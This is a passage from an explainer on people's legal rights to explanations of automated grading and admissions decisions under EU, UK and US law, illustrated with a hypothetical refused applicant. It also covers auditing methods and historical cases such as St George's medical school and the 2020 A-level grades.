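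The judges suggested one way to meet the standard, but left the Vienna court to decide whether it would be enough. For profiling like CK's, she could be told how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, the method that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed with Chris Russell in the same year that they denied the GDPR contained a right to explanation. A Shapley value would not fit the description, because it does not show what would have changed the outcome.

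The judgment also separates the explanation from the data. A different part of Article 15 gives people the right to access their data, which lets them check whether the details were recorded correctly. Someone in Ana's position should ask for both, in case the office recorded one of her marks wrongly.

The company could not refuse access simply by claiming a trade secret. An organisation that considers some of the information protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. EU law therefore does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. CK might still not see everything the company gives the court. The CJEU's ruling was also slow, coming more than five years after the Austrian judgment that CK was trying to enforce.

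### Two letters to Ana

Suppose Ana's university is in the EU, an exception in Article 22 allows it to decide automatically, and she asks for an explanation. The following reply would fail.

> Thank you for your enquiry. We assess all applicants with an automated tool that considers a range of academic and personal factors and gives each appropriate weight. Unfortunately, your score was below the level we require. Our supplier's method is confidential, so we cannot provide further details.

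Ana cannot tell from this which of her data the university used or how they led to a refusal, and attaching the supplier's technical manual would not help. "Appropriate weight" is no more informative than the "equal weighting" in CK's case. The university has also decided the confidentiality question for itself.

A reply that would probably satisfy the CJEU's test is not much longer.

> A computer program decided on your application by adding up points. No member of staff reviewed the result. The program used three details about you:
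>
> - Exam mark: 78 out of 100. Each mark is worth 0.05 points, so you received 3.9.
> - Essay: our reader gave it 4 out of 6. Each mark is worth 0.4 points, so you received 1.6.
> - College credit: we have no record that you earned any, so you received 0. Credit is worth 0.6 points.
>
> Your total was 5.5. We offer a place to everyone with 6.0 or more. If your other details had stayed the same, you would have received an offer with an exam mark of 88, an essay score of 6, or college credit.
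>
> If any of these details are wrong, or if you disagree with the decision, you can write to the head of admissions at the address below. She will look at your application herself and can change the decision.

This letter contains the whole formula, but a sum of three items, worked out with Ana's own numbers, is hardly the complex formula the judges had in mind. The letter also shows her what would have changed the result and gives her something to check. She might know that she did earn college credit and that her school never sent the record.

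The letter does not justify the weights or show how applicants from schools like Ana's fare overall. The CJEU's test requires neither, because it concerns only how the university reached its decision about her.

If the university used a black-box model instead, it could send a letter that looked much the same, with points taken from a feature attribution. That letter would meet the test only if those points reflected what the model had done. A later section examines whether they would.

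### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a second right, which covers some decisions that the GDPR misses. *Article 86*, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

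Annex III lists four uses in education: deciding people's access, admission or assignment to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes, including grading; assessing what level of education someone should receive; and monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests. Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated. If an admissions officer had weighed Ana's score against the rest of her file before refusing her, the GDPR right might not apply, but Article 86 could.

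The act might still not help her because, unlike the GDPR, it applies only to AI systems. Its preamble excludes systems that just carry out rules written by people, so if the admissions staff chose the weights themselves, their formula is probably not AI under the act.

Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. An article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar right. That seems right for fully automated refusals, but less so for admissions and grading, where staff are usually involved.

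BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the umbrella group of European consumer organisations, argues for a broader reading of the article. BEUC argues that the CJEU's reasoning in CK's case applies here too, and that an explanation should help people spot breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. It wants official guidelines to encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked and, if they refuse to explain one, to give reasons within a short deadline. The argument from purpose is good, but the main elements of a decision do not obviously include the quality of the training data, and no court has yet ruled that they do.

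On the wording of the legislation, people have had the right in Article 86 since 2 August 2026, though the date is less clear than it should be. The act was due to become generally applicable that day, and a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the same date for Article 86. Shortly before then, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX.

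A deployer has two arguments that Article 86 cannot yet be used. First, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Until those rules apply, a university could say that it has no high-risk system for Article 86 to cover. Second, under the transitional rule for older systems, the act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Read literally, the transitional rule would let a private university avoid Article 86 indefinitely if it installs a scoring tool in 2027 and never significantly changes it.

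The postponement also delays the deployer's duty to tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Until December 2027, an applicant may have a right to ask about an AI system without any right under the act to learn that the university used one.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, in force since February 2026. Organisations can now take significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in more circumstances than before, except where they use especially sensitive data such as health records. In return, they must give people information about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic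 behind a decision. British courts may take account of the ruling in CK's case but need not follow it.

The more detailed guidance comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), whose six types of explanation the first section listed. For Ana, they would work out as follows:

- Rationale: how her three details led to 5.5 points, and why that was too few.
- Responsibility: who built and runs the tool, and whom she can ask for a human review.
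- Data: which details the office used about her, and where it got them.
- Fairness: what the university did to avoid bias, and whether it treated her like similar applicants.
- Safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the tool is.
- Impact: how the university considered and monitors the tool's effects on applicants.

The second letter covers the first of these well and the next two in part, but leaves out the rest. The ICO's guidance therefore goes further than the CJEU's test. But the guidance is not a binding code, and the ICO expects organisations to choose the types that matter most in their setting.

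### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

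The official commentary on Regulation B offers lenders two ways to pick the reasons from a scoring system: find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants, or furthest below the average of those who only just passed. If Ana's university were a lender, her main reason under the first method would be her lack of college credit, which put her 0.3 points below the average applicant, compared with 0.2 for the essay and 0.1 for the exam. If applicants who just reach 6.0 average 78.8 on the exam and 4.7 on the essay, and 30% of them have credit, her main reason under the second method would be the essay, on which she loses 0.28 points, compared with 0.18 on credit and 0.04 on the exam. A letter based on either method would be lawful. The commentary does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and the rule does not require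 it to say what would have changed the result.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, which came close to banning unexplainable models in lending. In 2023 it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on the CFPB's sample form if it does not reflect the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its published view that complexity is no excuse, but lenders that use black-box models have the same duty as before because the statute and Regulation B still require specific reasons.

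### Colorado's disclosures

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved in May 2026, applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 about education, credit, jobs, housing, insurance, health care and public services. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by scoring or ranking people. The law applies to such decisions even when a human makes them. Spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning are exempt, though a university that merely reads refusals off a spreadsheet would find it hard to claim that exemption.

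The university would have to give notice before using the tool, and a prominent public notice would be enough. After a refusal, it would have 30 days to send Ana a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it, an explanation of her rights, and a simple way to ask for more information. If she asked, she could learn the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, as far as the developer had passed this information on.

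This list does not expressly include the reasons for the decision, although the state's 2024 law, which the new one replaces, called for the "principal reason or reasons". A letter stating that the university refused Ana and that a scoring tool ranked her below the cut-off might therefore satisfy the new law. How much Ana learns will depend heavily on the rules that the attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027 to clarify the disclosures. These rules may set standards for describing a tool's role and give examples for each sector.

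She could also have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations, so she could correct a mistyped exam mark but probably not the reader's 4 out of 6. Trade secrets receive more protection than in the EU, because the university may decide for itself to withhold them, as long as it tells her that it has withheld something. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law gives Ana no new right to sue.

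Educational institutions subject to the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal law on student records, can give the notices through the channels they already use under that law. They can also handle corrections and reviews through their existing procedures for student records and appeals, if those procedures offer a reasonable way to request both. This spares them a duplicate process and should work for a student who disputes an automated grade. It works less well for Ana, because FERPA does not count someone who has never attended an institution as its student. The Colorado law protects anyone whose access to an opportunity in the state is being evaluated, so a university that relied only on its FERPA procedures could leave refused applicants without a channel they are entitled to use.

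### California's right to the "logic"

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules closer to the European wording. From 1 January 2027, a person can ask a business that used automated technology for a significant decision about her to explain the technology's logic. The answer must let her understand how the technology processed her information to produce an output about her, and must tell her how the business used that output in its decision. Significant decisions include admission to academic programmes and the award of degrees or certificates.

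However, the rules cover only technology that replaces human decision-making or comes close to it. A decision falls outside them if a human reviewer understands the output, looks at other relevant information and has the power to change the decision. The rules also bind only a "business" as defined in California's privacy statute, which generally means a for-profit organisation above certain thresholds for revenue or the amount of personal data it handles. That would include a large for-profit college, but not the University of California, whose secret admissions formulas the first section described, or most private non-profit universities.

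### Common ground and differences

All these laws require an organisation to tell the affected person something about her own case, and they generally connect this to a chance to correct or challenge the decision. None of them bans black-box models outright or requires the organisation to publish its code. They differ most on whether the duty still applies when a human is involved in the decision, and on whether the person receives reasons or only a description.

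| Law | Would it cover Ana's refusal? | Does it apply if staff take a real part? | What would she learn about her result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, in the EU | Probably not | The procedure and principles actually applied to her data |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Only if the tool is legally a high-risk AI system | Yes | The tool's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK data protection law | Yes, in the UK | Probably not | Information about the decision and, on request, the logic |
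| ECOA | No, only credit | Yes | The specific principal reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Probably, from 2027 | Yes, if the tool affected the outcome | A description of the decision and the tool's role |
| California's rules | Only at a for-profit business, from 2027 | No | How the tool produced its output and how the business used it |

The laws with the widest reach tend to require the least detail. Colorado's law covers decisions even when staff took a full part in them, but it does not expressly require reasons. The CJEU's test requires a real explanation of how the organisation used the person's data, but a university may be able to avoid it by having an officer consider each file. ECOA has wide reach and requires specific reasons, but only for credit decisions.

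The rules also differ on when people must be told. In the EU and California, an organisation must tell people that it uses automated decision-making even if they don't ask, but Ana would have to request an explanation of her own result. In Colorado, the university must write to her about the refusal within 30 days, whether she asks or not.

A university that recruits in several of these places could use one letter for all of them. The second letter to Ana would meet most of these requirements if the university sent it with every refusal and added the tool's name, version and developer, the sources of her data, and a summary of her rights.

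## What must oversight bodies be able to see?

Regulators, auditors and university committees need evidence about the whole system: its purpose, training data, error rates for different groups, version history, usage logs and known limits. At Ana's university, for example, accurate refusal letters would not show a committee the gap between schools described earlier, whether the supplier changed the tool halfway through the admissions season, or how often staff overruled it.

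Legal scholars mostly accept that oversight bodies may see more than the affected person. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, Nannini's review of the debate, describes a layered reading of the GDPR in which individuals get meaningful information about decisions, while regulators and outside experts get deeper access. It also reports a worry that this access will achieve little if regulators lack the expertise to use it.

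### The technical file

The AI Act requires the provider to keep most of this evidence in a file. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. *Article 11*, in the European Commission's online text, says the provider must draw up this technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date, so that authorities can assess whether the system complies with the act. Smaller firms may use a simplified form.

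The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. If Ana's tool counted as high-risk AI, its provider would have to record what it designed the tool to optimise (first-year grades, perhaps), how much each parameter matters, where the training data came from and how people labelled it. The file must also contain test reports dated and signed by those responsible, the system's accuracy for particular groups, its possible discriminatory effects, and the changes made over its life. Annex IV also requires the rationale behind key design choices, which comes closer to justifying the weights than anything Ana could demand herself.

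Providers of AI systems used in education assess their own compliance, without an outside certifier. A regulator may never open the file unless a complaint or incident prompts it to.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It sets precise minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where the log must include the times of each use, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. It has no such list for admissions or grading. A provider might argue that it is enough to log when the tool ran and which version was used, but nobody could reconstruct Ana's refusal without her three recorded details and her score.

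### How transparent is "sufficiently transparent"?

Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the university receives instructions for use, but does not automatically receive the technical file. The system must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use ...". The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Some of the most useful items are conditional. The provider must include performance for specific groups and details of the training data only "when appropriate", and information that helps explain an output only "where applicable".

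The act sets no threshold for "sufficiently". Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, argues that good documentation of what a system can and cannot do will usually be enough. On his reading, providers would need an interpretable model or post-hoc explanations only in fields where nothing else deals with the risk. He reasons that nobody can yet measure interpretability well enough to set a threshold, partly because it depends on the audience. He also reasons that interpretable models may be less accurate and post-hoc explanations may be wrong. He suggests that telling users how uncertain an output is may sometimes help them more than explaining it. Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank whose members, including Amazon and Microsoft, supported the project, though he alone is responsible for its conclusions.

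The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* gives explanation techniques a larger role, as a direct source of the information Article 13 requires. This doesn't contradict Schnurr, because a technique can be one way to comply without being compulsory.

Suppose an admissions officer reads in the instructions that the tool relies mainly on exam marks and that its scores are typically within 0.4 points of those an experienced panel would give. The officer can then tell that Ana's 5.5 is a fairly clear refusal, but not which of her details produced the score. The article leaves open whether the officer can "interpret" the output. Schnurr's approach would allow stricter guidance for education, and there is a good case for such guidance because the officer has to judge individual applicants.

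Article 13 also ties the degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in one section of the act, but the affected person's right to an explanation falls outside that section, in Article 86. A supplier could therefore argue that its tool is transparent enough for the officer even if the university cannot explain the result to Ana.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. In its 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act, the European Commission acknowledged that standards and guidance for the high-risk rules were missing. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 were meant to help organisations determine whether a system is high-risk in the first place.

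### The university's own duties

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties, which start in December 2027 for education. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the university must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and serious incidents. It must also keep the logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control", in the wording reproduced by activeMind.legal. If the tool runs on the supplier's servers, the university may control very few of them.

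Six months is short for this purpose. An applicant refused in March might not complain until October, and CK's dispute over her phone contract lasted more than five years. A university should keep its records at least until the last appeal is over, as far as data protection law permits.

Article 27 also requires the deployer to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. The rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems. It covers public universities. It probably covers many private ones too, because the act's preamble gives education as an example of a public service. The assessment must describe how the university will use the tool, which groups it is likely to affect,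 what could harm them and who will oversee the tool. A committee could use the assessment to ask about applicants from schools without college-level courses before anyone had been refused.

EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, reports in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that these assessments survived pressure to weaken or remove them. It is concerned that deployers may now refer to their data protection assessments instead of repeating the material, which could narrow the exercise to privacy. Ana's tool could handle her data lawfully and still put her school at a disadvantage.

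### Colorado's shorter list

From January 2027, developers must give deployers in Colorado documents they can reasonably understand. The table compares these with what the AI Act requires.

| Evidence | AI Act: file for regulators | AI Act: instructions for the university | Colorado: documents for the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Yes | Yes | Intended uses and known harmful ones |
| Training data | Origin, selection and labelling | When appropriate | Categories of data, as far as known |
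| Accuracy by group | Yes | When appropriate | Not listed |
| Version history | Changes over the system's life | Changes planned in advance | Notice of material updates |
| Known limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Colorado General Assembly also requires instructions for monitoring and human review, and both developers and deployers must keep records for three years, much longer than the AI Act's minimum for logs. But developers do not have to supply test results or error rates, and because they must disclose only the limitations they know about, they have an incentive not to look for any.

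The duties also depend on whether the university built its tool or got it from someone else. An organisation that builds a tool only for its own use is not a "developer" under the law. If Ana's university wrote its own software, it would still have to keep records and notify applicants, but nobody would have to write the documentation required of developers. University committees should require that documentation themselves.

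### Testing from the outside

An auditor can learn a lot about a system without seeing its code, weights or training data, as long as she can submit cases and see the results.

The simplest method is to invent applicants and vary their details. Raising an exam mark should never lower a score, and a record submitted twice should get the same score both times. If the auditor knows that a tool adds up three weighted features, as Ana's original formula does, she can recover the weights with only four invented applicants. One has zero for everything, and the other three each have one point in a different feature and zero in the rest.

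In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two applications that differ in only one characteristic, such as sex or a name that suggests an ethnic background. If the results differ consistently, the tool is responding to that characteristic. This is good evidence of direct discrimination, but Ana's tool would pass any such test on schools because school is not one of its features.

Measuring error rates requires trusted answers to compare the system's decisions with. Suppose examiners re-mark a sample of essays that a grading tool has already marked, and they pass 300 by native speakers and 100 by second-language writers. The tool had failed 9 of the 300 and 12 of the 100. Its error rate on these essays is 3% for native speakers and 12% for second-language writers. The overall rate, about 5%, might seem tolerable to someone who didn't see this difference. This test is harder to do well in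 admissions, because the university can see how its admitted students perform but never finds out how the applicants it refused would have done.

Comparing groups' admission rates doesn't require knowing who should have been admitted. The best-known version of this comparison is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The agencies treated a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. An admissions committee can make the same calculation.

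Suppose that in one year the university gets 600 applicants from schools with college-level courses and 400 from schools without them. It admits 300 of the first group (50%) and 120 of the second (30%).

30% ÷ 50% = 60%

This is well below 80%, so the committee should investigate. The second group would have needed an admission rate of 40%, or 160 places, to meet the 80% threshold.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. If each group had only ten applicants and the university admitted five from one and three from the other, the ratio would again be 60%, but admitting one more from the second group would raise it to 80%. If a course admitted 95% of one group and 76% of the other, it would just meet the standard, although it would refuse 5% of the first group and 24% of the second.

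### What outside tests miss

The auditor cannot tell from the 60% figure what causes the gap. The tool may give too much weight to prior credit, which applicants from some schools cannot earn. Some schools may send their records late, so clerks enter zeros. Or the scores may be fine, and officers may make more exceptions for applicants from schools they know. The auditor can examine the first possibility by recalculating everyone's score without credit, but she needs the logs and the staff's records to examine the other two. She also cannot tell from the ratio whether the gap is justified. That depends on what the university wants from its students and whether prior credit is a fair sign of it.

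Tests also can't establish for certain how a system treats cases that nobody tried. Under the changed rule described earlier, prior credit helps only applicants with an essay score of 5 or 6. An auditor who added credit to Ana's record, which has an essay score of 4, would see no change and might conclude that credit doesn't count. With whole exam marks, there are only 101 × 7 × 2 = 1,414 possible applicants, so she could try them all. A tool with 20 features and ten possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations, so she would have to choose which cases to test. Knowing how the model works is the best guide to where it might behave oddly.

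Finally, a test covers only the model version that the auditor tested. If the supplier updates the model in February, a clean result from January proves little about decisions made in March. The logs should therefore show which version produced each score.

### Evidence held by the supplier

The supplier knows how it trained and tested the tool, while the university knows who applied and what happened to them, so often neither can work out alone how accurate the tool is for the university's applicants. For example, a supplier may report high accuracy on a test set from another country with different exams. Schnurr points out that the university needs to know whom the test data covered to judge whether the figures apply.

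Schnurr suggests that providers base their instructions on model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's uses, training, data and test results. These usually describe only the model, so he would extend them to cover the system around it. This matters for Ana's tool because a model card could describe the score correctly but omit the threshold. He also wants each new release to come with a list of changes, including changes in known risks. Deployers should, in his view, have a way to report problems, which they are often the first to notice.

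Deployers are themselves to blame for some of the missing evidence. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams at smaller companies tend to produce an organisational chart when asked about oversight. Adequate evidence would include the reviewer's name, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Many companies have record-keeping policies but cannot show that these cover the AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

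A university has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract. It could ask for error rates by group, warning of updates, copies of the logs, and a test account that an independent auditor is allowed to use. If the supplier says some of this is secret, the auditor can inspect it in confidence, much as a court could in CK's case.

### What outsiders can find at US universities

ACAI-US79, the audit of 79 US universities introduced in the first section, concerns institutions rather than models. Teleki and colleagues chose public and private research universities and teaching colleges from all four regions of the country. In December 2025 they collected links to official pages for the annotators to search. Three of the eleven items are about oversight of AI policy: whether the university has a faculty committee, whether it has a student committee, and whether it publishes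 a record of policy changes.

Annotators gave 1 point for a clear statement, 0.5 for a partial one, and none if the statement was absent, unclear, contradictory or could not be found in time. The main ranking counts all eleven items equally, so with three annotators a university could earn up to 33 points. The University of New Hampshire came first with 27 (82%), and the two lowest universities had 9 each (27%). Expertise in AI made little difference; the California Institute of Technology scored 44%. Even universities with high totals also did better on rules than on feedback and safeguards.

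The individual ranks are less reliable than this general pattern. Agreement among the annotators was low, at 0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Teleki and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that policies are unclear, which is reasonable up to a point, but annotators also disagree when they rush. Changing the weights of the four areas barely altered the overall order but moved one university 46 places.

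They also gave the task to a language model, which misplaced universities by 15 to 17 ranks on average and put Notre Dame 77th instead of 5th. They conclude that such audits still need human judgment. Noise in the human scores may explain some of the difference, but an oversight body would be unwise to rely on an automated audit with errors of that size.

The scores are minimums because universities may keep further procedures on internal sites. The audit's items do not cover admissions tools, so the audit cannot show whether universities hold the files described above.

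### What a person needs in order to override an output

The last safeguard in both laws is a human who can disagree with the tool. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets overseers understand the systems' limits, notice malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse those outputs, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on the system too much. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them support.

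Colorado defines meaningful human review more concretely. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that generated it. The definition does not entitle the reviewer to source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

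That exclusion matters little to the reviewer of a large neural network, since she could not interpret millions of weights, but it could matter a lot for Ana's formula. The supplier might name exam marks, the essay and prior credit as the principal factors but withhold their weights of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.6. The officer would not know that one more mark on the essay is worth as much as eight on the exam, the most useful fact for deciding whether to have the essay read again.

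An officer who sees only "5.5, refuse" can press an override button but has no basis for doing so. She needs Ana's transcript and essay, the details the office recorded, the points each one earned, and the threshold. If she finds that the essay deserves a 6, the score becomes 6.3 and she has a reason to put on file. A teacher checking an automated grade similarly needs the student's work, the marking criteria, the tool's result on each criterion, and a warning about the kinds of work the tool marks badly.

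Both also need time and the power to act. An officer who must confirm 300 scores in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If she can accept a score with one click but has to justify every override to a superior, she will probably accept most scores.

The university should record each override and the reason for it, and let the committee see the totals by group. If officers reverse 10% of refusals for applicants from familiar schools but only 2% for everyone else, they create a gap that no test of the tool would reveal.

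## What has happened in grading and admissions?

Schools and universities have used software to grade and select people for more than forty years, and its repeated failures are documented. Complex models are to blame less often than one might expect. In several of the best-known cases, the software did fairly simple arithmetic, and it harmed people because nobody outside the institution could check it or because it applied a public but unfair rule.

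### A points program at a London medical school

In the 1970s and 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places and interviewed about a quarter of the applicants. To save work and make the initial selection more consistent, Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, studied how the selection panel graded application forms and wrote a program to imitate it. He adjusted the program until, by 1979, its grades had a 90–95% correlation with the panel's, according to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the British Medical Journal. From 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

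The admissions program gave each applicant a score, and lower was better. The application forms did not record race, so the program used surname and place of birth instead. *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020) describes how Collier discovered this while he was a senior lecturer at the school. In November 1986 he happened to see an administrator, William Evans, entering applications on a screen that asked about sex and ethnicity. At Collier's request, Evans entered one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. The school would have interviewed the applicant with a score of 19 but rejected them with a score of 37.

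Collier had run a matched-pair test in a few minutes, without seeing any code. He and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found a penalty of 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, which add up to the 18 points Collier saw. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or race.

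The program was simple enough that staff could have understood it if they had looked, and some did. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential, partly so that Collier would not hear of it. Collier wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school chose its students. He received one reply, which did not answer his question, and the dean told him in a corridor that he would not understand the program. According to Collier, a senior committee had also reviewed the program before the school adopted it and found nothing wrong.

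Franglen's correlation of 90–95% is high, but it measured only how well the program copied the panel. According to the editorial, the program added no new bias and merely reflected what was already there. Comparing a model with past decisions cannot reveal that those decisions were unfair. The program did make the unfairness easier to prove, because it could grade the same person twice with a different sex and name, which nobody could have asked the panel to do.

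The makeup of St George's student body would also have been misleading. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked like one of the fairer schools. To judge its fairness, an inspector would have needed to know the percentage of applicants with non-European names, which nobody collected. The commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form. It also recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what any program they use contains, and that no one person be solely responsible for any stage of the process.

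A minister told Parliament that the school had accepted the findings and revised its procedures (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had previously turned down. Many of Collier's colleagues shunned him, and he was told he had lost any chance of a professorship. He eventually became a professor and received a public apology.

### Teacher ratings that nobody could recalculate

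The Houston Independent School District rated its teachers with EVAAS, software from the company SAS. EVAAS estimated how much a teacher's students had progressed on standardised tests compared with students across Texas. From the 2011–12 school year these ratings counted towards teachers' appraisals, and teachers could lose their jobs over low ratings. SAS treated the calculations as a trade secret. Teachers received their scores and a general account of the method, but could not calculate the scores themselves.

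The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014. Their expert got limited access to the software under a confidentiality order but could not reproduce the scores. The district admitted that it did not check them. In May 2017 Judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' main claim to go to trial. The US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job that someone is entitled to keep. Smith found that these teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct.

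Publishing EVAAS's secret code would have let an expert find mistakes, but teachers would still have had no practical way to get their scores corrected. EVAAS calculated all the teachers' scores together, so correcting one meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change everyone else's. The district therefore would not promptly correct a score even if somebody proved it was wrong.

The judge let SAS keep its secrets, but reasoned that a public body should stop using a secret method that denies people a fair procedure. He rejected the teachers' claim that the ratings were too inaccurate to be lawful, because the Constitution requires only that such a policy have a rational basis. A court can therefore uphold a bad measure if people are able to check it. The district settled in October 2017, agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000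 towards the union's legal costs.

### The A-level grades of 2020

England cancelled its school-leaving exams, A-levels, in 2020 because of the pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked schools for two things in each subject: the grade that teachers thought each student would have achieved, and a ranking of the students from strongest to weakest. It then calculated how many of each grade a school should get:

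share of a grade = past share at this school + (share predicted for this year's students − share predicted for past students)

Ofqual took the past share from the previous three years and based both predictions on the exams students had taken at 16. The full version also allowed for students without earlier results and adjusted the national totals. Suppose 10% of a school's history students had earned As in the past, and this year's students had done slightly better at 16, which added five percentage points. In a class of 20, three students would get an A. The student her teachers had ranked fourth would get a B, even if they had predicted an A.

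Teachers' predictions did count in small classes. Classes of about five or fewer received them unchanged, and classes of up to about 15 were graded partly on them. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they gained more from this exception. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

When students got their results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had lowered them because the unadjusted predictions would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%. Students protested, and on 17 August the government and Ofqual gave everyone the teachers' grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned the following week.

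Ofqual had consulted the public on its general approach, and on results day it published the method in a report of more than 300 pages. Outside scrutiny was weaker before then. The Royal Statistical Society offered two experts in the spring, but they would not sign the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted.

Once the method was public, the student ranked fourth could have received a short and completely accurate explanation that her grade depended on how students before her had done and where her teachers had ranked her. It could not have shown her what she might have done differently in an exam, because nothing she had written in one entered the calculation. She had no right to challenge her ranking either. The grade still lacked a justification, which a clearer account of the formula could not have supplied. The explanation strengthened the objection, since it confirmed that an excellent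 student at a historically weak school might have had no chance of a top grade.

### Explanations for the committee but not for applicants

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin built a tool called GRADE to deal with a growing number of applications to its doctoral programme. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen described it in a 2013 paper. They trained it on the department's past decisions, and it predicted how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Its inputs included exam results, the reputation of the applicant's previous university and words in letters of recommendation.

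GRADE used logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability, so it was much closer to Ana's formula than to a neural network. Reviewers, but not applicants, saw each score and the features that had influenced it most. The reviewers could then spend most of their time on borderline cases, and Waters and Miikkulainen reported that total reviewing time fell by at least 74%.

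Like Franglen's program, GRADE learned to copy a committee's decisions. Its developers reported that it did not rely on sex or ethnicity, but it could still have relied on proxies for them, such as an applicant's previous university. The university stopped using GRADE in 2020, the year it was criticized on social media. The department said it did so because the software had become hard to maintain, and that people had always looked at every application.

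Nobody has published evidence that GRADE treated particular applicants unfairly, or a thorough independent test showing that it didn't, so the case cannot support a strong conclusion about bias. It is more informative about disclosure. The method had been in print for seven years, but few applicants would look for an engineering paper to find out how a department would read their letters.

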